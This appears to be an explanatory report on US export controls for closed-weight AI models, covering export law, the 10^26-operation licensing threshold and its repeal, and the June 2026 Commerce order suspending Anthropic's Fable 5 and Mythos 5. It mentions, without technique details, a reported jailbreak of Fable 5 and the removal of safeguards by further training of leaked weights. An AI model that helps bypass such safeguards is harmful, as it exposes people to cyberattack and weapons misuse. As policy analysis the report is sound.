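# US Export Controls on Closed-Weight AI Models: The Compute Threshold and the Case for Restricting Access

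## Model weights, remote access and US export law

Export controls require people to get a government's permission before sending goods, software or technical knowledge to another country or to a foreign person. The United States applies them to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. Since October 2022 it has applied them to the most advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since January 2025 the Commerce Department has also tried to extend them to AI models, first based on the computing power used to train a model and then, in June 2026, by naming two models in a letter. The dispute is over whether the US government may decide who abroad can hold or use a private company's AI model, and whether it gains anything by doing so.

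A model of this kind is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) private and sell access to the models as a service. These are closed-weight models. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download their weights.

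### Copies, services and rented chips

A foreign user can access a model's capabilities by holding a copy of the weights, using the model remotely through a service, or renting chips to train or run a model. The developer's control over later use differs greatly among these routes.

A user who has a copy of the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model anywhere and for any purpose without the developer's knowledge. The user can also train the model further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The developer may have a contract or a legal claim, but it has no technical means of recalling the copy, whether it was bought or stolen.

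With remote access, the model's weights stay on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud partner. The user sends a request over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another's, and receives only the answer. The developer can ask who the customer is, keep records, refuse some requests and close the account. A post in National Law Review describes this as the structural difference between the leading American and Chinese models, because developers, and increasingly the US government, can cut off the American ones. However, developers can't always cut off only the users they need to. When Commerce ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep two models from all foreign persons, the company replied that it could not block foreigners alone at such short notice and disabled the models for every user worldwide, as the law firm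 Mayer Brown recounts on Mondaq (2026). A developer also cannot take back answers it has already given, and a user can keep them and train another model on them, a practice called distillation.

A customer who rents chips pays for computing time in somebody else's data center and brings its own software, data and weights. If a Chinese company trains its own model this way on American chips in Malaysia, no American model developer is involved, so none can cut off access. Any leverage lies with the chip supplier and the data center's operator, and the operator may know little about the work. In 2008, one company seeking advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, explained that it could not see which applications its customers ran. Rented chips also help anyone who has a copy of a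 model's weights but lacks the machines to run them.

Lawyers use "remote access" to mean both calling a model through its developer's service and renting chips, which causes some confusion. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access concerns chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the term there means using computing power in another company's data center, without any transfer of the hardware, software or technology to the customer.

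### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce its main authority over exports of this kind. BIS exercises that authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which exporters work through in steps.

The exporter first has to establish whether the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the regulations, this covers nearly everything located in the United States and nearly every item of US origin, wherever it is. It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of their value, usually 25 percent, or 10 percent for the most heavily sanctioned destinations.

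The foreign-direct-product rules extend US jurisdiction further. They apply to certain items made abroad with American technology, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from it, even if the finished product contains no American parts. From January 2025 to November 2026, the EAR contained such a rule for model weights. If a foreign data center's controlled chips or servers were subject to the EAR, so were the weights of a sufficiently large closed model trained there, whatever their destination.

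An item within BIS's jurisdiction does not necessarily need an export license. To find out whether it does, the exporter checks the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In ECCN 4E091, which BIS created in January 2025 for the weights of the largest closed models, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Anything within BIS's jurisdiction that has no entry of its own falls into a residual class called EAR99, which exporters can send to most places without a license. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS deleted 4E091 in November 2026. Unpublished American weights presumably now belong in EAR99, unless BIS tells a particular company otherwise.

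Whether an export needs a license depends on the entry, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Some entries apply to only a few countries, but the one for model weights applied worldwide. A license exception lets exporters ship without applying for a license if they meet its conditions. The January 2025 rule had an exception for small quantities of chips, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) puts at up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, for each recipient each year.

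An exporter that fits no exception has to apply for a license, and BIS often announces in advance how it will tend to rule. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect approval unless officials find a specific reason to refuse. A presumption of denial puts the burden on the applicant and in practice is close to a ban. For model weights, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the presumption of approval covered France and 17 other destinations, most of them US allies. Applications for other destinations faced a presumption of denial.

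All of this presupposes an export, which the law defines more broadly than everyday usage does. Sending an item out of the country in any manner, including electronically, is an export. So is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Even a conversation or a look at a document can be a release if it reveals the technology. The general rule on deemed exports doesn't cover object code, the compiled form in which a program runs. A foreign employee in the United States may therefore run a controlled program in circumstances where her employer would need a license to show her its source code.

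BIS can also impose a license requirement without using the public list, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter. From then on, the company needs a license for the transactions stated in the letter. The regulations allow this where BIS sees particular dangers, such as a link to weapons of mass destruction or to a foreign military intelligence service. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, that it does not publish them, and that broader public rules often follow. In April 2025, one such letter stopped Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China. The public learned of it from Nvidia's filing to investors, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter, but it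 covered every foreign person in the world.

The most important exclusion for AI is that "published" technology and software are not subject to the EAR. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines publishing as making something available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting a file on a public website is enough. Open weights therefore generally fall outside export control, although Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) cautions that a model's license terms can affect whether they do. Selling subscriptions to a chatbot does not publish the underlying model, because subscribers receive answers but not the weights.

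Somewhat perversely, BIS has jurisdiction over weights that a developer keeps private but not over weights it publishes for everyone, including people in China. BIS could in principle narrow this exclusion, as it has for some encryption software and for computer files from which a machine can directly produce a firearm, which remain controlled even after they are posted online. It made no such exception for model weights in January 2025, so the controls described here apply only to closed models.

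### One model, three users

Suppose an American company keeps the weights of a closed frontier model on servers in Virginia, and three foreigners want to use it.

If a French engineer at the company in California is given the model's weights, or unpublished details of how to train it, her employer is releasing technology to a foreign person. BIS treats that as an export to France, although nothing has left the building. Whether the company needs a license depends on how the list treats that technology and that country. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule no longer applies once she becomes a US permanent resident or citizen. If she had become a Canadian citizen after becoming a French one, BIS would normally treat the release as an export to Canada, because it goes by her most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If she only types questions into the finished product, as a subscriber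 would, she sees neither weights nor source code, but the June 2026 order required a license even for that use.

A bank in Brazil uses the model from São Paulo through the company's service, which raises the question of whether anything has been exported. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considered foreign customers who use a program on an American server without downloading it. It concluded that no software is exported, because the customer sends data to the server and gets processed data back, though technology might be exported in some cases. On that reasoning, neither the bank nor the company needs a license. But the reasoning depends on where the software is located. If the bank asks for a copy of the weights to run in its own building, perhaps to keep its clients' records in Brazil, sending them out of the United States would clearly be an export. So would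 moving the weights to a server in São Paulo to give faster answers, even if the bank never receives the file. Under the January 2025 rule, an application to send the weights to Brazil would have faced a presumption of denial.

In the harder Chinese case, a laboratory in Shanghai uses the model through an account that its subsidiary opened in Singapore. The 2014 reasoning about software applies here too, but other parts of the EAR depend on the user and the purpose, regardless of where the use takes place. Several of the chip controls, for example, apply to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company's offices are. Some duties also apply to services that involve no export. BIS (2009) advised that an American provider of computing services needs a license if it knows that its service will directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere,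 or on missiles in certain countries.

The laboratory could also save the model's answers and rent advanced chips in Malaysia to train its own model on them. For years this looked lawful. The same 2009 opinion held that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and that the provider need not ask about a customer's nationality. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that after Washington restricted chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of advanced AI chips, and companies that could not lawfully buy the chips appeared free to rent time on them in those countries. The November 2026 rule addresses this trade by requiring a license for chips bound for data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power.

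Export lawyers are familiar with cases in which an engineer has access to a model's weights or a bank wants its own copy, but not with cases in which a bank or laboratory only sends the model questions. Tech Policy Press observes that lawmakers and officials designed export control powers for discrete transfers of an identifiable item, whereas a frontier model on an API is continuously available to callers. Most of the legal argument since June 2026 has been about this mismatch.

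### Timeline

- **October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, under which developers must report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- **May 2024:** Reuters reports that the Commerce Department is considering export controls on closed-weight models.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which creates ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the largest closed models.
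- **May 2025:** Commerce announces in a press release of May 13, as Pillsbury recounts, that it plans to rescind and replace the January rule, and it declines to enforce the rule in the meantime.
- **June 2026:** Commerce tells Anthropic by letter on June 12 that it needs a license before any foreign person may use its Mythos and Fable models.
- **November 2026:** BIS's rule on remote access to chips takes effect on November 19, by the account in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and removes ECCN 4E091.

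## Licensing models by training compute

The Commerce Department under President Biden held that exporting the weights of the most capable closed models should require a license, and that officials could identify those models by the amount of computation used to train them. Foreigners could still use the models through the developers' services. The threshold, 10^26 operations, came from an earlier presidential order that only required companies to report what they were doing.

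### The October 2023 order

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, placed reporting duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public health. A company planning a model can't easily tell from that definition whether the duties will apply, so the order directed the Commerce Department to set technical criteria and supplied numerical thresholds to use until then.

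Under these interim numbers, a developer had to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. It was presumably lower because such models are far smaller than chatbots and more directly relevant to designing pathogens.

A separate threshold applied to owners of large computing clusters. It covered machines in a single data center, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would carry out 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real training runs usually reach less than half that speed, so a month is more realistic.

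Developers had to report their current and planned training runs, who owned and held the resulting weights, and how they protected both. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behavior out of a model. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, those results had to cover biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. Cluster owners had to disclose each cluster's location and computing power.

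Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industries that matter to national defense. The order did not let Commerce stop a company from training a model, releasing it or sending it abroad.

In September 2024, after a pilot survey, BIS proposed a permanent version. Companies would report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months, and BIS could send them follow-up questions. The agency never finished that rule, and President Trump revoked the order itself on January 20, 2025. By then, BIS had written the same threshold into the export regulations. Those rest on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act, so the revocation left them in force.

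### Estimating training compute

Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations. A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it makes a prediction, in what engineers call the forward pass. The training software then works backward through the model to find out how each weight should change. A technical note in the January 2025 export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives the arithmetic for a simple one-layer model. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition during the forward pass, which makes two operations. The backward pass needs twice as many, so four. With N parameters, each token costs about 6N operations, and training on D tokens costs about

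6 × N × D operations.

Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

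Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so for them N is the number used per token. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, training it on the same 17 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold.

A developer chooses the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) before training starts, so it knows months in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. This makes training compute a convenient measure for regulators. Outsiders can calculate it only if the developer publishes both figures. Meta did so for Llama 3.1, but the leading closed-model developers generally keep them secret, so any rule based on training compute relies heavily on companies classifying their own models.

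BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that, for a given model design, more training compute is associated with better performance, and noted that developers usually set a "compute budget" at the outset. It also promised to consider better measures if any appeared. Supporters of compute thresholds usually propose a more limited use for them than BIS did. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), for example, calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny.

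### From reporting to licensing

Reuters reported in May 2024 that Commerce was considering restrictions on exports of closed-weight models, and that officials might use the threshold from the October 2023 order, 10^26 operations, to decide which ones. Its unnamed sources stressed that the department was far from a finished proposal. No released model was thought to have reached the threshold, so the control would have applied only to future models, although the research group Epoch AI considered Google's Gemini Ultra close.

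BIS published the finished rule on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes the rule's model provisions as the first export controls on AI model weights. Most of the rule concerned chips. It required licenses for them worldwide and limited how much computing power most countries could import.

The controls on chips and weights were meant to work together. BIS reasoned that model designs and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but are useless without trained weights. A foreign government that wants a frontier model must either obtain existing weights or train its own model, which takes thousands of advanced chips. By controlling both chips and weights, the United States would control both ways of acquiring a frontier model. The controls would also give officials time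 to study the risks of each generation of models, and developers time to build safeguards, before copies spread around the world.

BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. First, models below it were already stored all over the world and had foreign equivalents, so controlling them would have achieved little. Second, although most models trained with 10^26 operations or more did not exist yet, government experts agreed that this next generation would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security.

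The export rule did not include the biological threshold. A model trained on DNA sequences with 10^24 operations would have been at ten times the reporting threshold in the October 2023 order, but its developer could have exported the weights without a license under the new control.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The control list entry reads, "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" The technical notes define parameters as any values the model learns in training. Operations include those used in the initial training and everything that follows it, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), but not those used in collecting and cleaning the data.

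The most complicated note in BIS's text covers training data generated by another model. Without it, a developer could distill a very large model into a smaller one that keeps much of the skill but has a low operation count. Under the note, if more than 10 percent of a model's training operations use unpublished data from a single other model, the operations used to generate that data also count toward the total. In that case, if the other model's weights are unpublished, the operations used to train it count as well.

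Suppose a company trains a closed "teacher" model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^24 to generate answers with it. It then trains a "student" with 2 × 10^25 operations, 30 percent of them on those answers. The student's own training is a fifth of the threshold, but its official count also includes the teacher's training and the generation of the answers. The total is 1.12 × 10^26, so the student's weights need a license. If the teacher had been an open-weight model, the count would have been only 2.2 × 10^25. If several closed models supply the data, only the one with the most training operations counts, and each operation is counted once.

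This works when one company owns both models. A company that distills a competitor's model generally cannot find out how much compute went into the teacher, so it cannot complete the sum. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on problems and learns from its own attempts. BIS treated different versions of a model as the same data-generating model, so on a natural reading the compute spent on those attempts also counted once reinforcement learning passed a tenth of the total.

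Published weights were exempt. BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations, judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and concluded that for now their benefits outweighed their risks. Small companies build products such as translation tools on them, and independent researchers use them to study safety. The exemption extended to a private model that someone had built from a published one, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The preamble, which explains the rule but does not bind anyone, gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.)

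### Who could receive the weights

The worldwide license requirement had one exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which depended on a list of places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. BIS chose places whose governments had measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served common interests. Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India were not on the list.

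The location of the recipient's headquarters mattered most. A company based in a listed country could receive weights without a license at its offices anywhere except Macau and the countries in BIS's group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran, provided it stored them in a facility that met BIS's security conditions. The American company described earlier could therefore have put its own weights on a server in such a facility in São Paulo without applying for a license.

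| Recipient of controlled weights | Treatment under the regulation |
|---|---|
| French company in Paris, with secure storage | No license needed |
| American developer's own secure server in São Paulo | No license needed |
| Brazilian bank in São Paulo | License needed, presumption of denial |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris | License needed, presumption of denial |
| French bank's branch in Shanghai | License needed, no presumption stated |
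| Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a developer in California | No license needed under this entry |

Many descriptions of the rule get the presumption of denial wrong, partly because BIS described it inconsistently. In one passage of the preamble, BIS wrote that it would apply the presumption to "every license application" for these weights, and lawyers writing on LexBlog repeated the statement. A later passage applies it by destination. The binding regulation applies it to end users that are headquartered outside the listed countries or whose ultimate parent is. A Chinese company's Paris subsidiary was therefore subject to the presumption, which it would have avoided under a destination test.

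As the last row of the table shows, BIS waived the usual license requirement for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in a listed place, which includes every American developer. The waiver mattered because American laboratories employ many foreign researchers, and without it they might have had to apply for permission to let their own staff work. It presumably would not have covered a visiting academic with no job at the company, and it did not apply to the separate anti-terrorism controls for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

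### Models trained abroad, storage and cloud providers

The foreign-direct-product rule for weights described above also covered developers outside the United States. The weights rule worked because BIS extended a similar rule for chips at the same time. The chip rule had applied only to certain groups of destinations, but from January 2025 it covered advanced chips sent to any destination, including those made in Taiwan and installed in France.

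A French developer that trained a large closed model on such chips near Paris could have sold a copy of the weights to a German company with secure storage without a US license. It would have needed a license to sell a copy to an Indian company, even though the developer, the data center and the customer were all outside the United States, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on uncontrolled equipment would not have removed the license requirement, because BIS specified that the further-trained version stayed within its jurisdiction.

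BIS's guidelines set unusually specific conditions for storing controlled weights. A facility had to meet federal security standards for highly sensitive data, and an outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. No one who had worked for the government, military or an intelligence service of China or another D:5 country could have unescorted access, and people who had worked for companies from those countries needed extra vetting.

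The guidelines also required operators to store the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data, and to cap the rate at which information could leave through each connection. A connection fast enough to extract the full weights within six months could offer only narrow functions, such as answering queries. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes. Copying it out over six months requires only about 127 kilobytes per second, far less than an ordinary home internet connection can carry, so the restriction to narrow functions would have applied to nearly any useful connection.

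The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives companies 120 days from publication to comply with most of the rule, but a year, until January 15, 2026, to meet these security conditions.

BIS also worried that foreign companies could get around the control by training models through subsidiaries in the United States. For example, the US subsidiary of a Singaporean company might rent chips in Virginia from an American cloud provider and use them to train a large model. The weights are still in the country when the provider hands them over, but the subsidiary can send them to its parent in seconds. BIS added this situation to its list of "red flags", the warning signs that exporters must look into. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a license or tell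 the customer that it needed one. If the provider did nothing and the weights went abroad unlicensed, BIS might treat the provider as having aided the violation.

### A threshold that rises with open models

A fixed threshold would have stopped making sense once open-weight models caught up. An American company would then have needed permission to send a customer in Mexico a model no better than one the customer could download for free. BIS anticipated this problem and added a second note to the entry, which let the control's lower limit rise as open-weight models improved.

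Under that note, a closed model was not controlled if its training took fewer operations than someone would need to match the most capable published model. BIS required the comparison to assume the most efficient published training methods and to measure capability on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. Developers could classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. They could also ask BIS for a ruling.

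In practice, the licensing threshold was 10^26 operations or the estimated number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. BIS added that improvements in training methods should not lower the second number.

Suppose that in March a laboratory publishes a strong open-weight model, and officials estimate that matching it with the best published methods would take 3 × 10^26 operations. The licensing threshold rises from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, which needed a license in February, no longer needs one, but a closed model trained with 5 × 10^26 still does. In September somebody publishes a training method that halves the number of operations needed to match the open model, to 1.5 × 10^26. The threshold stays at 3 × 10^26, so the first company does not need a license for weights it has been exporting all summer. In December a better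 open model appears, which would take 6 × 10^26 operations to match even with the new method. The threshold rises again, and the second closed model no longer needs a license.

The open model can come from anyone, so a release by a Chinese laboratory lifts the control on American closed models just as an American release would. BIS accepted this because it reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or divert a closed model when a better one was available to everyone. The control was meant to last only as long as closed models led open ones. Making it last longer would have required slowing down open releases, which BIS had decided not to do.

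The wording did not fully match that reasoning, however. In the preamble, BIS described the exclusion as covering closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the note itself compares amounts of compute. A developer with better secret methods could use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model well ahead of anything published, and in the example above, its weights could still be exported without a license after March. A less skillful developer could use 5 × 10^26 operations on a model worse than the open one and still need a license. Widely used benchmarks measure general ability, such as answering science questions or writing code, so two models with the same average score could differ a good deal in how much they would help someone build a weapon.

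### API access and the case for guarding weights

The rule did not prohibit foreigners from using controlled models through an API. BIS said the rule placed no new restrictions on APIs or user applications, because its strategy concerned the physical location of weights and large chip clusters. Approved data-center operators abroad could also keep offering API access and renting out chips for running models. BIS said this would change only if computing resources in the United States came under equivalent restrictions.

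Critics can fairly object that this leaves open the main route to misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a pathogen does not need the weights, because a subscription to the finished product is cheap and requires only a laptop. Weights are much harder to use. The two-terabyte model in the example above would need at least 25 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold it. BIS illustrated the danger of diversion with a terrorist organization that obtains a model's weights, but a small group of that kind would probably find it more practical to open an account under a false name. A foreign state with its own data centers is more likely to benefit from a stolen copy.

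The reply to this objection is that nobody can recall a copy of the weights, and whoever has one can train away the developer's safeguards. BIS feared that a single leak could permanently give its recipient the model's full capabilities, and that further leaks would then be hard to prevent. If a developer discovers a month after release that its model gives working advice on nerve agents, it can add a filter to its API that afternoon, but it can do nothing about a copy in somebody else's data center.

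That is a good reason to guard weights more strictly than access, since a mistake with access can be corrected. But it does not show that guarding weights is enough to prevent misuse. The rule left misuse through the API to whatever safeguards developers chose to adopt. The October 2023 order had at least required developers to report the results of tests for dangerous abilities to the government, and Trump revoked it five days after the export rule was published. How much the models help attackers is disputed, but if they help a great deal, the rule did little to stop attackers who could pay for API access.

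The license requirement would also have had less effect than its severity suggests. By BIS's own assessment, developers already kept their most advanced closed weights to themselves. They were not selling copies to customers in Brazil or India, so BIS would have had few applications to deny, and a license requirement does not prevent theft. The rule's main practical effect would probably have come from its storage conditions, which would have required American companies and their partners to protect weights on foreign servers to a common standard. But these conditions applied only to weights that went abroad. The rule created no new security duties for developers that kept their weights in the United States, where a foreign intelligence service could still try to steal them.

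### Non-enforcement and repeal

Companies never had to comply with these requirements. BIS had set May 15, 2025, as the start date for most of the duties, but on May 13 the Trump Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it. BIS had received 67 public comments by about then, according to docket data (Bureau of Industry and Security 2025).

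Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new regulatory requirements (Star Tribune, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*). It also said the rule had created tensions with trading partners by relegating them to "second-tier" status, according to Swanson (2025) in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler promised a strategy of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. These objections applied to the rule as a whole, and most of the public argument had been about chips. Commerce did not say whether it opposed licensing model weights in itself.

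The announcement also left the legal position unclear for a year and a half. BIS had stopped enforcing the rule but had not removed it, and Pillsbury observes that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce explained that it had only begun the rescission process, and that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. In its May 2026 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO agreed that announcing a planned rescission was not a final action.

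On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House's regulatory review office a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's published agenda had described this project as rescinding "portions" of the January 2025 changes and replacing them with a more streamlined framework, so BIS may have meant to keep some of the changes at that stage. With the rule withdrawn, the entry for model weights was still in the regulations in June 2026, when Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic.

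BIS formally repealed the January 2025 framework, including ECCN 4E091, in November 2026 as part of its new rule on remote access to chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS noted in the rule that the framework "has never been enforced". Some of the chip controls returned in a different form. Besides the limits on remote access described earlier, exporters now need licenses to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. The summary in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists new duties for data centers, chip exporters, foundries and packaging companies, but no new control on model weights.

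## Licensing a named model: the June 2026 order

After a model's release, testers may discover an ability that the developer missed, or users may find a way around the safeguards. Such discoveries can change the danger the model poses without changing its training compute. Officials in the second Trump administration have therefore defended a control that lets the government stop access to a particular model based on its abilities and safeguards, whatever its training compute. They imposed it on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and lifted it after eighteen days.

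### The government's case

Commerce gave no public explanation when it issued the order. BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended it a month later, on July 14, while answering members' questions at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the BIS budget. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked for a much larger enforcement staff and did not mention Anthropic. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told members that the order reflected "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Kessler added that the government assesses frontier models independently, and pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute.

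*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a more detailed account that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave in June. A partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 (a way around its safeguards). Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By this account, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export law as a last resort.

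Timing is a sensible argument for acting by letter. Nobody can predict every way a model's safeguards might fail, so some dangers will emerge only after the model has millions of users. A public rule takes months to write, whereas a letter takes effect when the company receives it, and Commerce can cancel it once the company has fixed the fault. A short interruption to a commercial service seems acceptable if the alternative is leaving an attack tool within reach of foreign intelligence services. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt much of the legal reasoning, but they accept on Mondaq that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis.

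Anthropic partly agrees with the position. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and technically grounded. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay, with third-party assessment and protection against political favoritism. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether the government should ever stop a model than about who decides, on what evidence and under which law.

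### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity work.

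At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a license to export, reexport or transfer in-country either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world and to its own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and PYMNTS relayed Bloomberg's report in *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

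Under the export regulations, a "foreign person" is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. Because the definition depends on legal status rather than location, a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Ohio counted as foreign, and Anthropic could not have complied by blocking internet addresses outside the country. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the letter gave it no time to build one. Within hours, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

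Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order the same evening. It wrote that the letter included no details of the security concern, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report it believed had prompted the order and concluded that other public models could do the same things without any bypass. After two more weeks of review with the government and Amazon, the company still maintained that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. These are a developer's findings about its own product, and Commerce released no evidence at the time that outsiders could use to check them.

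On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes its central finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also draws on the letter and attributes the change to steps Anthropic had taken to address the risks. The exemption covered the partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees.

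Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so for a few more days nobody could use it, even though some organizations could use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards. The difference makes some sense because Anthropic and the government knew who the Mythos partners were, whereas anyone with a subscription could use Fable when it was available.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls this the start of a fragile truce. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. By the company's figures, it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according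 to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reports their view accurately, it is awkward for Kessler, who had cited CAISI as the place where Commerce assesses such risks.

Anthropic also announced four commitments. It would give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It would set up teams and provide computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. The company described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It published them on the day the controls ended but did not call them conditions of the withdrawal.

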